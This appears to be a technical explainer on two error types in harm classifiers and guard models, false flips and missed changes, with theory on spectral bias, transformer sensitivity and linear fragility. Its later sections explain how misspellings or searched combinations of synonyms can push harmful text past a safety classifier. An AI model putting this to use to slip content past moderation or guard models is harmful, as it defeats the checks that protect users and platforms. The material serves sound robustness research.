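# Oversmoothing and Adversarial Fragility in Text Classifiers

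## The two errors and how they are defined

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, online platforms use them to find abusive comments, and companies that run chatbots use them to check users' prompts and the chatbot's responses. For this last job, developers often train a language model to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Such a model is usually called a guard model.

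Classifiers that screen text for harm can make two errors that seem to contradict each other. In the first, a small edit makes a harmful text harmless, or the reverse, but the classifier's label doesn't change. In the second, an edit changes the label without changing the text's meaning.

### A score and a threshold

A classifier normally computes a score for the text and compares it with a threshold. The verdict is "harmful" if the score is at or above the threshold and "harmless" if it is below. Some moderation services supply only the score. For instance, Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes models that score a comment on several attributes, including insult, profanity and threat. Publishers or developers then decide how to use the scores.

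A guard model may seem to have no score, since its output is simply the word "safe" or "unsafe". But a language model produces each word by first giving every candidate a number and converting those numbers into probabilities, and researchers can read off a score at that point. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, take the number u that the model assigns to "unsafe" and the number s that it assigns to "safe", and compute

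p = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

If u and s are equal, p is 0.5, and if u is larger by 2, p is about 0.88. The verdict is "unsafe" when p reaches the threshold. *TWGuard* (2026) likewise takes its score from the probability of the first word produced by Llama Guard, Meta's guard model. In *OpenGuardrails* (2025), the operator can set the threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones.

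The rule that turns a classifier's probabilities into a verdict can be more complex than a single comparison. The guard described in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) computes a new probability at every step of a chatbot's response. It flags the response after one step with a very high probability or two consecutive steps above a lower threshold, and the flag then stays on.

### The true label and the two boundaries

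A verdict is wrong if it differs from the text's true label, which is the label that careful human judges, applying the stated policy, would give it.

The policy matters because people who go by their own feelings often disagree. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. One group judged whether each post personally felt hateful. The other two judged whether it met the criteria for hate speech, one with detailed guidelines and the other with only a short definition. Average agreement was 93.72% in the group with guidelines, 73.90% in the group that judged by feeling and 72.50% in the group with the short definition. Because people choosing between two labels often agree by chance, the researchers also computed Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this and was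 0.78, 0.20 and 0.15 respectively. Annotators given a short definition therefore agreed no more than those who judged by feeling. Röttger and colleagues add that even good guidelines have gaps where annotators must use their own judgement, so some texts will not have a firm true label.

Now take a classifier that screens for threats. Its policy counts a text as harmful when the writer announces an intention to injure the reader. Under that policy "I will hurt you" is harmful and "I will not hurt you" is harmless. "I wil hurt you" is harmful too, since a missing letter does not make a threat any less of one. (One can imagine a setting in which "I will not hurt you" is sinister, and a real platform's policy would have to deal with that. For the example, take the words at face value.)

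The same text can have different true labels under different policies. Ding and colleagues sort texts into five tiers of severity, from benign to extreme, and define three policies. The strict policy treats only the benign tier as safe, the moderate policy also allows the low tier, and the loose policy allows the moderate tier as well. A text in the low tier is therefore harmful under the strict policy and harmless under the other two.

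The true boundary divides the texts whose true label is harmful from those whose true label is harmless. It is awkward to picture this boundary as a line, because no text lies halfway between "I will hurt you" and "I will not hurt you". Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, instead treat a boundary as a partition of all possible inputs, each with its label attached. The boundary near a particular text is then the labels of all the texts within some small distance of it. The definition works with any measure of distance, such as the number of words that differ.

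The learned boundary is where the trained classifier's score crosses the threshold. It divides texts by the classifier's verdicts, just as the true boundary divides them by their true labels. An operator who moves the threshold changes only the learned boundary. When a platform rewrites its policy, the true boundary moves, but the learned one stays where it is at least until someone retrains or adjusts the classifier.

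"I will hurt you" and "I will not hurt you" form a contrast pair: two texts that differ by a small edit and have opposite true labels. The true boundary passes between them, but the learned boundary may not.

### Missed changes and false flips

Suppose the threat classifier correctly flags "I will hurt you". Adding "not" is a label-changing edit because it reverses the true label, so the prediction should change too. Dropping an "l" from "will" is a label-preserving edit, so the prediction should stay the same.

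| Text | True label, and right verdict | Error if the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "I will hurt you" | harmful | none: this is the starting text, which the classifier gets right |
| "I will not hurt you" | harmless | missed change (the verdict stays "harmful") |
| "I wil hurt you" | harmful | false flip (the verdict turns to "harmless") |

Formally, let f(x) be the label the classifier assigns to a text x, and let O(x) be the true label. O stands for "oracle", the conventional name for an imagined judge who is always right. Let x be a text that the classifier labels correctly, so f(x) = O(x), and let x' be an edited version of x.

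- A false flip is a case where f(x') ≠ f(x) while O(x') = O(x).
- A missed change is a case where f(x') = f(x) while O(x') ≠ O(x).

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines the two errors this way for images, and *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) does so for text.

In a false flip, the edit changes the classifier's verdict but not the true label, while in a missed change, it changes the true label but not the verdict. Because the classifier must be right about x, either error means that it is wrong about the edited text, so f(x') ≠ O(x'). With only two labels, the classifier is right about x' if the verdict and the true label both change or both stay the same, so every error on an edited version of a correctly classified text is exactly one of these two types. The same wrong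 verdict can be the other type if one starts from a different text, as *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) points out.

Missed changes and false flips can each be either false alarms or missed threats, so the two distinctions are different. The missed change in the table is a false alarm, because the classifier flags a harmless sentence. But if the classifier correctly labels "I will not hurt you" as harmless and keeps that label after "not" is deleted, the missed change is a missed threat.

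The definitions also need a limit on how far x' may be from x. Tramèr and colleagues explain that without one, finding a missed change would be trivial. One could replace "I will hurt you" with an unrelated harmless sentence that the classifier happens to flag, but this would show only that the classifier makes mistakes somewhere. For images, researchers usually limit the size of the change in the pixels. Chen and colleagues instead give each text a set of permitted edits. They allow any number of words to be replaced with synonyms when searching for false flips, but only one word to be replaced with an antonym when searching for missed changes.

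Replacing a word with a synonym doesn't always preserve the true label, and replacing it with an antonym doesn't always change it. Chen and colleagues give the example of "the whole race of human kind", whose meaning changes when "competition" replaces "race". An antonym may replace a word that has no bearing on the label. An edit is label-preserving or label-changing depending on the true label before and after it, and a list of synonyms is an unreliable guide to that. So is the number of characters changed. Changing "I will hurt you" to "I wil hurt you" removes one letter and preserves the true label, while changing "I will now hurt you" to "I will not hurt you" replaces one letter and reverses the label.

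Some edits produce text that people could not sensibly label. The oracle that Tramèr and colleagues use may put such inputs into a "garbage class", and they do not count as missed changes. For example, if someone scrambles a threat into a meaningless string of letters and the classifier still flags it, the classifier has not missed a change, because the string has no new true label.

Changing the threshold cannot always repair both errors. Suppose the threat classifier gives "I will hurt you" a score of 0.93, "I will not hurt you" 0.88 and "I wil hurt you" 0.41. With the threshold at 0.5, it gets only the first text right. Raising the threshold to 0.9 repairs only the missed change, and lowering it to 0.4 repairs only the false flip. No threshold repairs both, because the harmless sentence has a higher score than the misspelt threat.

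### Other names for the same two errors

Researchers in different fields discovered, or at least named, these errors separately, and their terms are inconsistent. Jacobsen and colleagues, who work on images, call a false flip a perturbation-based adversarial example and a missed change an invariance-based one. Tramèr and colleagues keep "invariance" but replace "perturbation" with "sensitivity".

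Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, study systems that write replies, and divide their edits into "Should-Not-Change" and "Should-Change" strategies. The first group includes swapping neighbouring words and paraphrasing. The second includes adding a negation. In their illustration, which is close to the threat example, a system that brings coffee in response to "I want some coffee" should do something else when told "I don't want some coffee". For these edits they require only that the reply be different, because a request has many acceptable replies.

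*Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) uses the terms oversensitivity and undersensitivity for systems that answer questions about a passage. Its test for undersensitivity is stricter than the definition above, because a case counts only if the system gives its old answer a higher probability after the edit than before. The invented scores don't meet this test, since the probability falls from 0.93 to 0.88, but the verdict on "I will not hurt you" is still wrong.

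| Source | False flip | Missed change |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobsen and colleagues | perturbation-based | invariance-based |
| Tramèr and colleagues | sensitivity-based | invariance-based |
| Niu and Bansal | over-sensitive | over-stable |
| Welbl and colleagues | oversensitive | undersensitive |
| Chen and colleagues | fickle | obstinate |

Chen and colleagues chose "fickle" and "obstinate" to avoid the confusion that the older names cause. Invariance is good when the edit is a typo and sensitivity is good when the edit adds a "not", while "stability" sounds good whatever the edit.

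Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) use the terms more loosely in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*. They call a system oversensitive if a small change to an essay moves the score a lot, and overstable if a large change moves it little. Read literally, this definition would make a threat classifier oversensitive for responding correctly to the word "not".

The term "adversarial example" is similarly ambiguous. In its broadest sense, it covers any input designed to make a classifier go wrong, which includes both errors. Most research uses it only for false flips. That is why Gardner and colleagues, whose hand-written contrast sets typically contain label-changing edits, call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of their method.

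Oversmoothing and adversarial fragility are tendencies, not single errors. Oversmoothing is the tendency of a learned classifier to vary too little where the true label changes sharply, which causes missed changes. Adversarial fragility is the tendency to produce false flips under small edits, especially when someone searches for them. "Oversmoothing" also has an unrelated and better-known meaning, the growing similarity of node or token representations in the deeper layers of a network. *Resolving Oversmoothing with Opinion Dissensus* (2025) and *Revisiting Over-smoothing in BERT from the Perspective of Graph* (2022) use the term in this second sense, which concerns internal representations, not verdicts.

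A classifier with the first tendency responds too little to changes in its input, and one with the second responds too much. Both faults have been reported in the same models, even though they sound like opposites and one would expect a smoother classifier to have less of the second. Jacobsen and colleagues describe deep networks as both too sensitive and too invariant, and Singla and colleagues attribute both faults to the same essay scorers in their paper's title.

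## Theory: why learned boundaries come out too smooth

In a missed change, the classifier's score moves too little when the true label flips. In the invented threat example, adding "not" barely lowered the score. Neural networks tend to learn functions that vary slowly, which explains part of oversmoothing, and the rest depends on what the training data contain. Researchers have studied this tendency mostly on curves, images and strings of bits, and only a little on text.

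### Spectral bias

The frequency of a function here means how quickly its output rises and falls as the input changes, not how often a word occurs. For example, the wave sin(2πkz) completes k cycles as z goes from 0 to 1, so its frequency is k. Fourier analysis rewrites almost any function as a sum of such waves, in which the low frequencies give the broad shape and the high frequencies give the fine detail. A sudden jump, such as a label that flips between two neighbouring inputs, needs high-frequency waves, and without them it becomes a gentle slope.

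Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce its error. It corrects the low-frequency part of the error first. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, call this tendency spectral bias. They trained a network on 200 evenly spaced points from a sum of ten waves, with frequencies 5, 10 and so on up to 50. The network matched the slow waves before the fast ones, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest and failing to match it therefore added more to the error.

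They suggest two reasons. A network can only contain strong high-frequency waves if its output can change steeply, and the size of its weights limits how steep it can be. Weights grow gradually during training, so steepness comes late. The other reason is that adjusting a weight has less effect on the fast waves than on the slow ones. At high frequencies, the speed at which training removes the error at frequency k is at most proportional to

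1/k^Δ

where Δ is at least 1 and depends on the direction in which one moves through the input space. If Δ is 2, a wave with ten times the frequency has a speed limit a hundred times lower.

High-frequency waves are also easier to destroy. Rahaman and colleagues shifted all the weights of trained networks slightly in random directions and found that the high-frequency waves lost much more of their height than the low-frequency ones. Many weights have to fit together precisely to produce fast variation, so only a small share of the possible weight settings produce it.

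### Tests on images

Images have too many dimensions for anyone to compute all the waves directly, so Rahaman and colleagues looked for spectral bias in an indirect way. They took handwritten digits from two classes of the MNIST dataset and trained a network on a target that contained deliberate noise:

τ(x) = τ₀(x) + β sin(k‖x‖)

Here τ₀(x) is the correct label, 0 or 1, and ‖x‖ is the length of the vector of the image's 784 pixel values, so it increases with the amount of ink. The noise rises and falls as the ink increases; β sets its height and k sets its frequency. The researchers then measured the network's error on other images against the correct labels.

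Low-frequency noise harmed the network's performance, and the harm grew with the noise's amplitude. High-frequency noise barely affected the network's best result, even at high amplitude. The network reached that result early in training, when it had fitted the digits but not yet the noise. Later it fitted the noise too, and its error on the correct labels rose again.

In a further experiment, they split the network's output into wave-like components computed from the images, so they could directly observe the order in which the network learned them. The network matched the correct labels most closely around the 200th training step, and learned the faster-varying components of the noise only afterwards.

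Learning low frequencies first helped with these digits because the high-frequency part of the target was noise. In a harm classifier, the high-frequency part includes every place where one word reverses the label. Frequency alone does not distinguish this detail from noise, so gradient descent learns both late.

A network may not learn a pattern at all if the pattern varies fast enough. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, tested larger networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They added noise to each label by taking a share of the probability away from the correct class and spreading it evenly over all ten. The share oscillated as ‖x‖ increased. The networks fitted low-frequency noise almost immediately, but they never learned noise of high enough frequency within 250 passes through the 50,000 training images. Wider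 networks fitted a given frequency more readily.

However, the same study found that as training went on, the network's output varied more slowly between photographs of the same class and faster between photographs of different classes. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues gradually blended one photograph into another, usually through 50 to 100 intermediate images. They recorded the network's output at each step and calculated what share of its variation was high-frequency. They did this for 200 pairs from each class and 200 pairs from each of the 45 combinations of two classes.

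The gap was wider in more accurate networks, and it widened when the researchers added training images. It also widened on ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, although variation within a class increased in some networks too. So a trained network is not smooth everywhere. Its output can change quickly where the label changes in its training data. But random photographs of different classes, such as a frog and a lorry, are far apart, so a sharp change between them does not show that the network would respond to a tiny edit that reverses the label.

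### Average sensitivity

No text lies halfway between the two members of a contrast pair, so theorists need a measure of variation that works for discrete symbols. They usually study strings of n bits as a simple stand-in for texts of n words, and they measure variation by average sensitivity.

Let f be a function that gives one of two outputs for each string. Its sensitivity at a string x, written s(x, f), is the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the output. The average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ strings:

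asₙ(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ s(x, f)

The function FIRST simply returns the first bit. Flipping that bit changes the output and flipping any other bit does nothing, so its average sensitivity is 1 at every length. PARITY returns whether the number of ones is even or odd. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so its average sensitivity is n, the highest possible. For strings of three bits, the eight sensitivities add up to 8 for FIRST and 24 for PARITY, which gives averages of 1 and 3. (An average can conceal strings where a function is far more sensitive, as it does for MAJORITY, which returns whether ones outnumber zeros.)

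*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) relates sensitivity to frequency. Just as a curve can be built from waves, any function of n bits can be written as a weighted sum of parities, each taken over some subset of the positions. The size of the subset corresponds to the frequency. If the function's outputs are +1 and −1, the squared weights add up to 1, and the average sensitivity is the average subset size, with each subset counted in proportion to its squared weight. PARITY uses a single subset containing all n positions, and FIRST uses a single subset containing one.

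### Why transformers have trouble with sensitive functions

Nearly all language models, including those that developers turn into guard models, are transformers. Each position in a transformer gathers information from the others through attention, which is a weighted average, so one symbol in a long input usually makes little difference to the result. Hahn and Rofin start from earlier proofs that, without a component called layer normalisation, flipping one bit changes the output at any other position by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the input length.

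Layer normalisation can restore the difference. It divides the internal values at each position by their standard deviation. If the values are nearly equal, their standard deviation is close to zero, so the division greatly magnifies a tiny difference. Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer needs either this magnification or very large weights to compute a highly sensitive function on long inputs. Because the magnification depends on the values being almost exactly equal, a small random change to the weights tends to spoil it.

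This affects training. If error is the height of a landscape in which each point is one setting of the weights, gradient descent moves downhill. A good solution in a wide valley is easy to reach, and small shifts in the weights barely raise the error there. A sharp minimum is more like a narrow pit. It is harder to reach, and small shifts raise the error more. Hahn and Rofin measure sharpness as the average squared change in the output when the weights shift by a small step in a random direction.

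They prove that for outputs of +1 and −1 and long enough inputs, the sharpness is at least about asₙ(f)/n, however small the step. For PARITY this bound is 1, the same as the error of a network that outputs 0 on every string. For FIRST the bound is 1/n, which falls towards zero as the input gets longer, so the theorem does not predict a sharp minimum.

Their experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits are consistent with this. The sharpness of transformers trained on PARITY rose steadily with length. For FIRST and two other functions whose sensitivity grows more slowly, sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. During training on 25-bit PARITY, sharpness jumped just as the error dropped to zero, as one would expect if training had just found a narrow minimum.

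Hahn and Rofin also tested how transformers label inputs they have not seen. They assigned random labels to all 1,024 strings of ten bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of them, and had the transformers label the whole set. The transformers' labels had a lower average sensitivity than the original labels, which means the learned function was smoother than the true one. The smaller the training set, the lower the sensitivity.

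The two researchers acknowledge that the theorem is limited in scope. It describes very long inputs and gives no precise figures for inputs of ordinary length. It covers encoders, in which every position can attend to the whole input, and leaves open whether decoders, the kind of model behind most chatbots, face the same limits. It also describes the shape of the landscape but not the path that training takes through it.

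#### What two papers from 2026 add

Transformers fail on PARITY even though all but the very shallowest can compute it with the right weights. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove that the average sensitivity of any function computed by a one-layer transformer grows no faster than roughly √n, which rules out PARITY. Two layers are enough under some impractical assumptions from earlier constructions. Their own four-layer construction avoids those assumptions and uses standard attention. LLaMA 7B, an early open language model, has 32 layers, so lack of depth is not the obstacle. The proof does not show that gradient descent would find the right weights, and in practice gradient descent has trouble finding them.

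Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, study how much of the space of possible weights each function occupies. Besides average sensitivity, they consider the number of strings with zero sensitivity, where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. They prove that, with probability 1, a transformer with random weights has many such strings once the input is long enough, whereas a function picked at random from all functions of n bits has at least one only about 63% of the time.

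PARITY has no strings with a sensitivity of zero, and neither does FIRST, because flipping the first bit always changes the output. The theorem therefore rules out FIRST on long enough inputs, even though its average sensitivity is only 1. However, Kövér and colleagues found in their own experiments that transformers reliably learn FIRST at moderate lengths, and they note that the difficulty may appear only at lengths beyond those used in practice. The theorem also applies to random weights. Extending it to trained networks relies on the argument that training seldom reaches functions that random weights almost never produce, and on experiments in which the bias towards low sensitivity persisted after training.

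A transformer can get around the difficulty with PARITY by writing out intermediate results. If it records the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each step depends on only a few symbols. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a simplified kind of attention, the number of steps must grow in proportion to the length of the input. A guard model that gives its verdict in its first word cannot write any of these steps first.

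### A rule that turns on one word

Recognising a negated threat is much easier than computing PARITY. Suppose one bit records whether a text contains a threat, another records whether "not" negates it, and the remaining n − 2 bits are irrelevant. The text is harmful when the threat bit is 1 and the negation bit is 0.

| Threat | Negation | Label | Single flips that change the label |
|---|---|---|---|
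| 1 | 0 | harmful | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | harmless | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | harmless | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | harmless | 0 |

The four cases are equally common among bit strings, so the average sensitivity is (2 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1, the same as for FIRST, however long the text is. The theorem of Kövér and colleagues also doesn't apply to the rule, since a quarter of all strings have a sensitivity of zero. Nothing here suggests that the rule lies in a narrow minimum of the landscape.

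A function that depends on only k of its n bits is k-sparse, and its average sensitivity is at most k. The negation rule is 2-sparse. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) tested how well transformers learn such functions. Given 30,000 training examples of 40-bit strings, transformers could not learn the parity of all 40 bits, but they learned the parity of four particular bits without being told which four, and applied it correctly to new strings. That parity is harder to learn than the rule in the table, because flipping any of the four bits always changes the answer.

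The transformers could still learn the four-bit rule from 2,500 training strings, but with 1,000 they fitted the training strings and failed on new ones. Bhattamishra and colleagues also could not get good results on 100-bit strings with five relevant bits.

Negation in real text is also more complicated than a single bit. The word "not" can appear anywhere in a sentence, and it does not always cancel the threat: "I will not rest until I hurt you" is still harmful. A classifier has to work out what "not" applies to, so the real rule involves more words than the table does. The rule is still fairly sparse, because most words in a long message are irrelevant to it.

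There is little evidence from actual text. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained networks to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using two datasets, SST and IMDB. As with bit strings, the networks learned functions of low sensitivity first and more sensitive ones later. But the researchers did not find the consistent convergence to low-sensitivity functions that they had seen in transformers trained on bit strings. Networks trained on text therefore seem to learn in the same order, but may not end up with the same bias toward low sensitivity.

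Architecture alone therefore does not explain why a classifier would miss a negation. Transformers can represent the negation rule, and they learn similar rules well when fitting the training examples requires them.

### How rarely the rule matters in training

In the experiment with four relevant bits, flipping any one of them changed the label of every string, so every training example carried some evidence about the rule. But in a collection of ordinary messages, most harmless messages contain no threat and most threats contain no negation, so a classifier can label nearly all of them correctly by recognising threatening phrases.

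Suppose one training text in 1,000 belongs to a contrast pair. A classifier that got all of these texts wrong would lose 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A classifier that ignores the edit and gives both texts in a pair the same label would lose only half as much, because it gets one of the two right. It could be 99.95% accurate overall and still miss the change in every pair.

Gradient descent works on a smoother measure of error than accuracy, but the stakes are just as small there. A common measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Say that one text in 100 contains a threatening phrase and that "not" cancels the threat in a tenth of those, or one text in 1,000 overall. A classifier that takes no account of "not" does best by giving all the texts with the phrase a score of 0.9. Its average error on them is

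−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33

Averaged over the whole collection, this is 0.0033. Training starts with an error of 0.69, which is the error of a classifier that gives every text a score of 0.5, so learning what "not" does would remove less than half a percent of it. Until the classifier learns this, it flags every negated threat, because it scores them 0.9, well above a threshold of 0.5.

Even if learning the exceptions brings only a small gain, a large network that trains for long enough can drive its error on the training texts close to zero. This leaves open how long the network gets the exceptions wrong, and whether it then learns the rule behind them or just memorises them. Bhattamishra and colleagues have some evidence on the timing. They randomly flipped the labels of 5% to 20% of the training strings. Transformers learned the true sparse rule perfectly but at first did not fit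 the flipped labels, so with 10% flipped, their training accuracy settled at about 90%. In some runs, they fitted the flipped examples too after much more training. Bhattamishra and colleagues add that Tänzer and colleagues (2022) saw similar behaviour when they adapted large language models to a word-labelling task with noisy labels.

These exceptions were 50 to 200 times as common as the contrast texts in the example, and the transformers still failed to fit them for a while. But the comparison is loose, because randomly flipped labels follow no rule and a network has to fit each one separately. If it learns what "not" does in some negated threats, it gets others right as well. It would therefore probably learn negation sooner than an equal number of random errors, but these experiments don't show how much sooner.

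When the training data don't fully determine what function a model should learn, the preference for smooth functions helps determine the result. For example, when Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on fewer labelled strings, the transformers learned less sensitive functions. Similarly, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that more training images made a network's output vary faster between classes. They cite theoretical work by Basri and colleagues in which a network learns fast variation sooner in regions where the training examples are dense. If a collection has thousands of plain threats and hardly any negated ones, a classifier has few examples from which to learn a boundary between them, and the smoothest choice is to label both as harmful.

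Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem. Developers usually test a classifier on texts held back from the same collection, where contrast pairs are just as rare. A classifier that has learned to handle negation will score at most 0.1 points higher than one that has not, and random variation can easily hide the difference. Many developers also stop training when the score on the held-back texts stops improving. On the MNIST digits, stopping then would have prevented the model from learning the noise, but on text it may also prevent the model from learning a rule that matters for only one message in 1,000.

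The coverage argument is still an inference for text classifiers. Apart from the word-labelling result, its supporting experiments used bit strings and images, and none varied the share of contrast pairs in a text classifier's training data. If the argument is right, raising that share should reduce missed changes even if the architecture stays the same.

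## Theory: how one classifier can make both errors

A preference for smooth functions helps explain missed changes, such as when a classifier's score hardly moves after someone adds "not". The same classifier can also make false flips, in which a missing letter pushes the score across the threshold. This seems puzzling if the classifier is smooth, but a score can vary little overall and still depend on the wrong parts of a text.

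### One region of disagreement

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) uses the term "error region" for the set of texts whose verdict differs from their true label. These texts lie between the learned boundary and the true one, so the region would be empty if the two boundaries coincided.

An edit that turns a correctly classified text into a misclassified one changes either the classifier's prediction or the true label, but not both. The edit crosses only the learned boundary in a false flip and only the true boundary in a missed change.

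Both errors therefore end in the same region, and the same misclassified text can be an example of either error, depending on the starting text. Suppose the threat classifier wrongly flags "I will not hurt you" and wrongly passes "I wil hurt you", but correctly classifies all the starting texts below.

| Starting text | Misclassified text | Boundary crossed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I will hurt you" | "I will not hurt you" | true | missed change |
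| "I will never hurt you" | "I will not hurt you" | learned | false flip |
| "I will hurt you" | "I wil hurt you" | learned | false flip |
| "I wil help you" | "I wil hurt you" | true | missed change |

So the mix of errors a test finds depends partly on the tester. Someone who starts with threats and negates them will record missed changes, while someone who starts with reassurances and rephrases them may reach the same texts and record false flips. Limiting the size of the edit can rule out false flips for some texts. For example, one-word edits can't reach a misclassified text by a false flip if no correctly classified text with the same true label is within one word of it.

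Some definitions of an adversarial example leave out some of the classifier's errors. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three, which compare the new prediction f(x') with the old prediction f(x), the old true label O(x) or the new true label O(x'). If the classifier was right about x, the first two comparisons are the same. Suppose it correctly flags "I will hurt you", which is then changed to "I will not hurt you". Under the first two definitions, clearing the new sentence counts as a failure and flagging it does not, although clearing it is correct. Only the comparison with O(x') counts both kinds of error and nothing else.

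Even a small error region can be close to most inputs. Diochnos and colleagues prove this for strings of n bits that are all equally likely. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of them. The region that stays farthest from the other strings is a ball, such as the 1% of strings with the fewest ones. The number of ones in a random string averages n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2. The lowest 1% have at most about n/2 − 1.17√n ones, which is about 2.33 standard deviations below the average. Changing about 1.17√n ones to zeros therefore moves a string with n/2 ones into the region, and half of all strings are at least that close.

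For strings of 10,000 bits, this is 117 changes, or just over 1% of the string. An error region with any other shape is at least as easy to reach from half of the strings. The proof does not show whether the changes would produce a false flip or a missed change. It also does not apply to real text, which is nothing like a uniform sample of bit strings. Diochnos and colleagues say the same of images and voices.

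### A scorer with a single cue

An invented scorer shows how little it takes to produce both errors. Suppose a policy counts a text as harmful if the writer expresses contempt for a group of people. The classifier computes

score = −1 + 2a

where a is 1 if it recognises a hateful phrase and 0 otherwise. It flags the text if the score is at least 0. Negation has a weight of 0, so it does not appear in the formula.

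| Text | a | Score | Verdict | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate immigrants" | 1 | 1 | harmful | harmful |
| "I don't hate immigrants" | 1 | 1 | harmful | harmless |
| "I haet immigrants" | 0 | −1 | harmless | harmful |
| "I respect immigrants" | 0 | −1 | harmless | harmless |
| "I don't respect immigrants" | 0 | −1 | harmless | harmful |

Compared with the first text, the negated sentence is a missed change and the misspelt one is a false flip. Both errors happen because the score depends on only one cue. "Don't" has no effect on the score because it isn't part of the cue, while the misspelling changes the score because it destroys the cue. The formula is very simple, so a false flip does not require a complicated or jagged function, only a score that depends on something a harmless edit can disturb.

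Giving negation a negative weight fixes one error but worsens the other. Suppose the score is −1 + 2a − 2m, where m is 1 when the text contains a negation. "I don't hate immigrants" then scores −1 and correctly passes, but "I don't respect immigrants" scores −3, which puts it even further from being flagged, as it should be.

No other choice of weights can get all four correctly spelt sentences right. Let b be the constant in the score, and let h, p and w be the weights of a hateful phrase, a positive phrase and a negation. The right verdicts require:

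- "I hate immigrants": b + h ≥ 0
- "I don't respect immigrants": b + p + w ≥ 0
- "I don't hate immigrants": b + h + w < 0
- "I respect immigrants": b + p < 0

Adding the first two conditions gives 2b + h + p + w ≥ 0, but adding the last two gives 2b + h + p + w < 0. These cannot both be true. Moving the threshold does not help, because it has the same effect as changing b.

The difficulty is that negation has to raise the score of one phrase and lower the score of the other, whereas an additive score must move both in the same direction. A term that combines the two cues solves it:

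score = −1 + 2a + 2m − 4am

This gives 1 to the two harmful sentences and −1 to the two harmless ones. Neural networks can compute this rule, which is the parity of two bits, and transformers have learned the parity of four. The proof therefore describes one way of scoring that a network may learn and doesn't limit what it can learn. It also shows why good results on negated threats are weak evidence that a classifier can handle negated praise. The additive repair works when all the phrases are hateful, so a classifier can pass that test without having learned what negation does in general.

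### Smooth but fragile

The scorer made a false flip because one edit removed its only cue. A score can also be fragile when no single part of the input matters much. Take a score that adds up 10,000 coordinates, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and suppose that the threshold is 0 and an input has a score of 2. If someone shifts every coordinate by 0.03 in whichever direction lowers the score, the total change is

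10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3

and the score falls to −1. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel. The typical total is then

√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.03

so the score stays close to 2. The two shifts change each coordinate by the same amount, but one has a hundred times the effect of the other.

This score contains no fast waves, and its slope is the same everywhere, so it would look very stable if tested with random noise. But if n is the number of coordinates, m the average size of a weight and ε the size of the shift in each coordinate, an aligned shift changes the score by εmn. This change grows in proportion to n, even though each coordinate still moves by only ε. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that such linear behaviour is the main reason neural networks are vulnerable.

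They tested the idea on a simple weighted sum that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an aligned shift of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of images shifted this way. Training it on random noise of the same maximum size made almost no difference, with error rates of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another.

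To apply the argument to neural networks, Goodfellow and colleagues also had to assume that a network behaves almost linearly around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. Many networks divide the space of inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. An image and its adversarial version lay in different regions, not in the same one as the assumption implies, and the network was less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. This counts against linearity as a full account of how real networks fail. The arithmetic still shows that a smooth score can be fragile, and the score can still fall steadily along a path that crosses many regions.

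An attacker can't shift a word by 0.03 but can combine many small word changes. If each word in a 20-word message has five acceptable synonyms, there are 6²⁰ versions of the message, or nearly four quadrillion, counting the original words. If the best synonym for each word lowers an additive score by 0.15, replacing all 20 words lowers it by 3. The effects of randomly chosen synonyms would partly cancel out. So a classifier can handle ordinary rewording correctly and still fail when someone searches for the worst combination.

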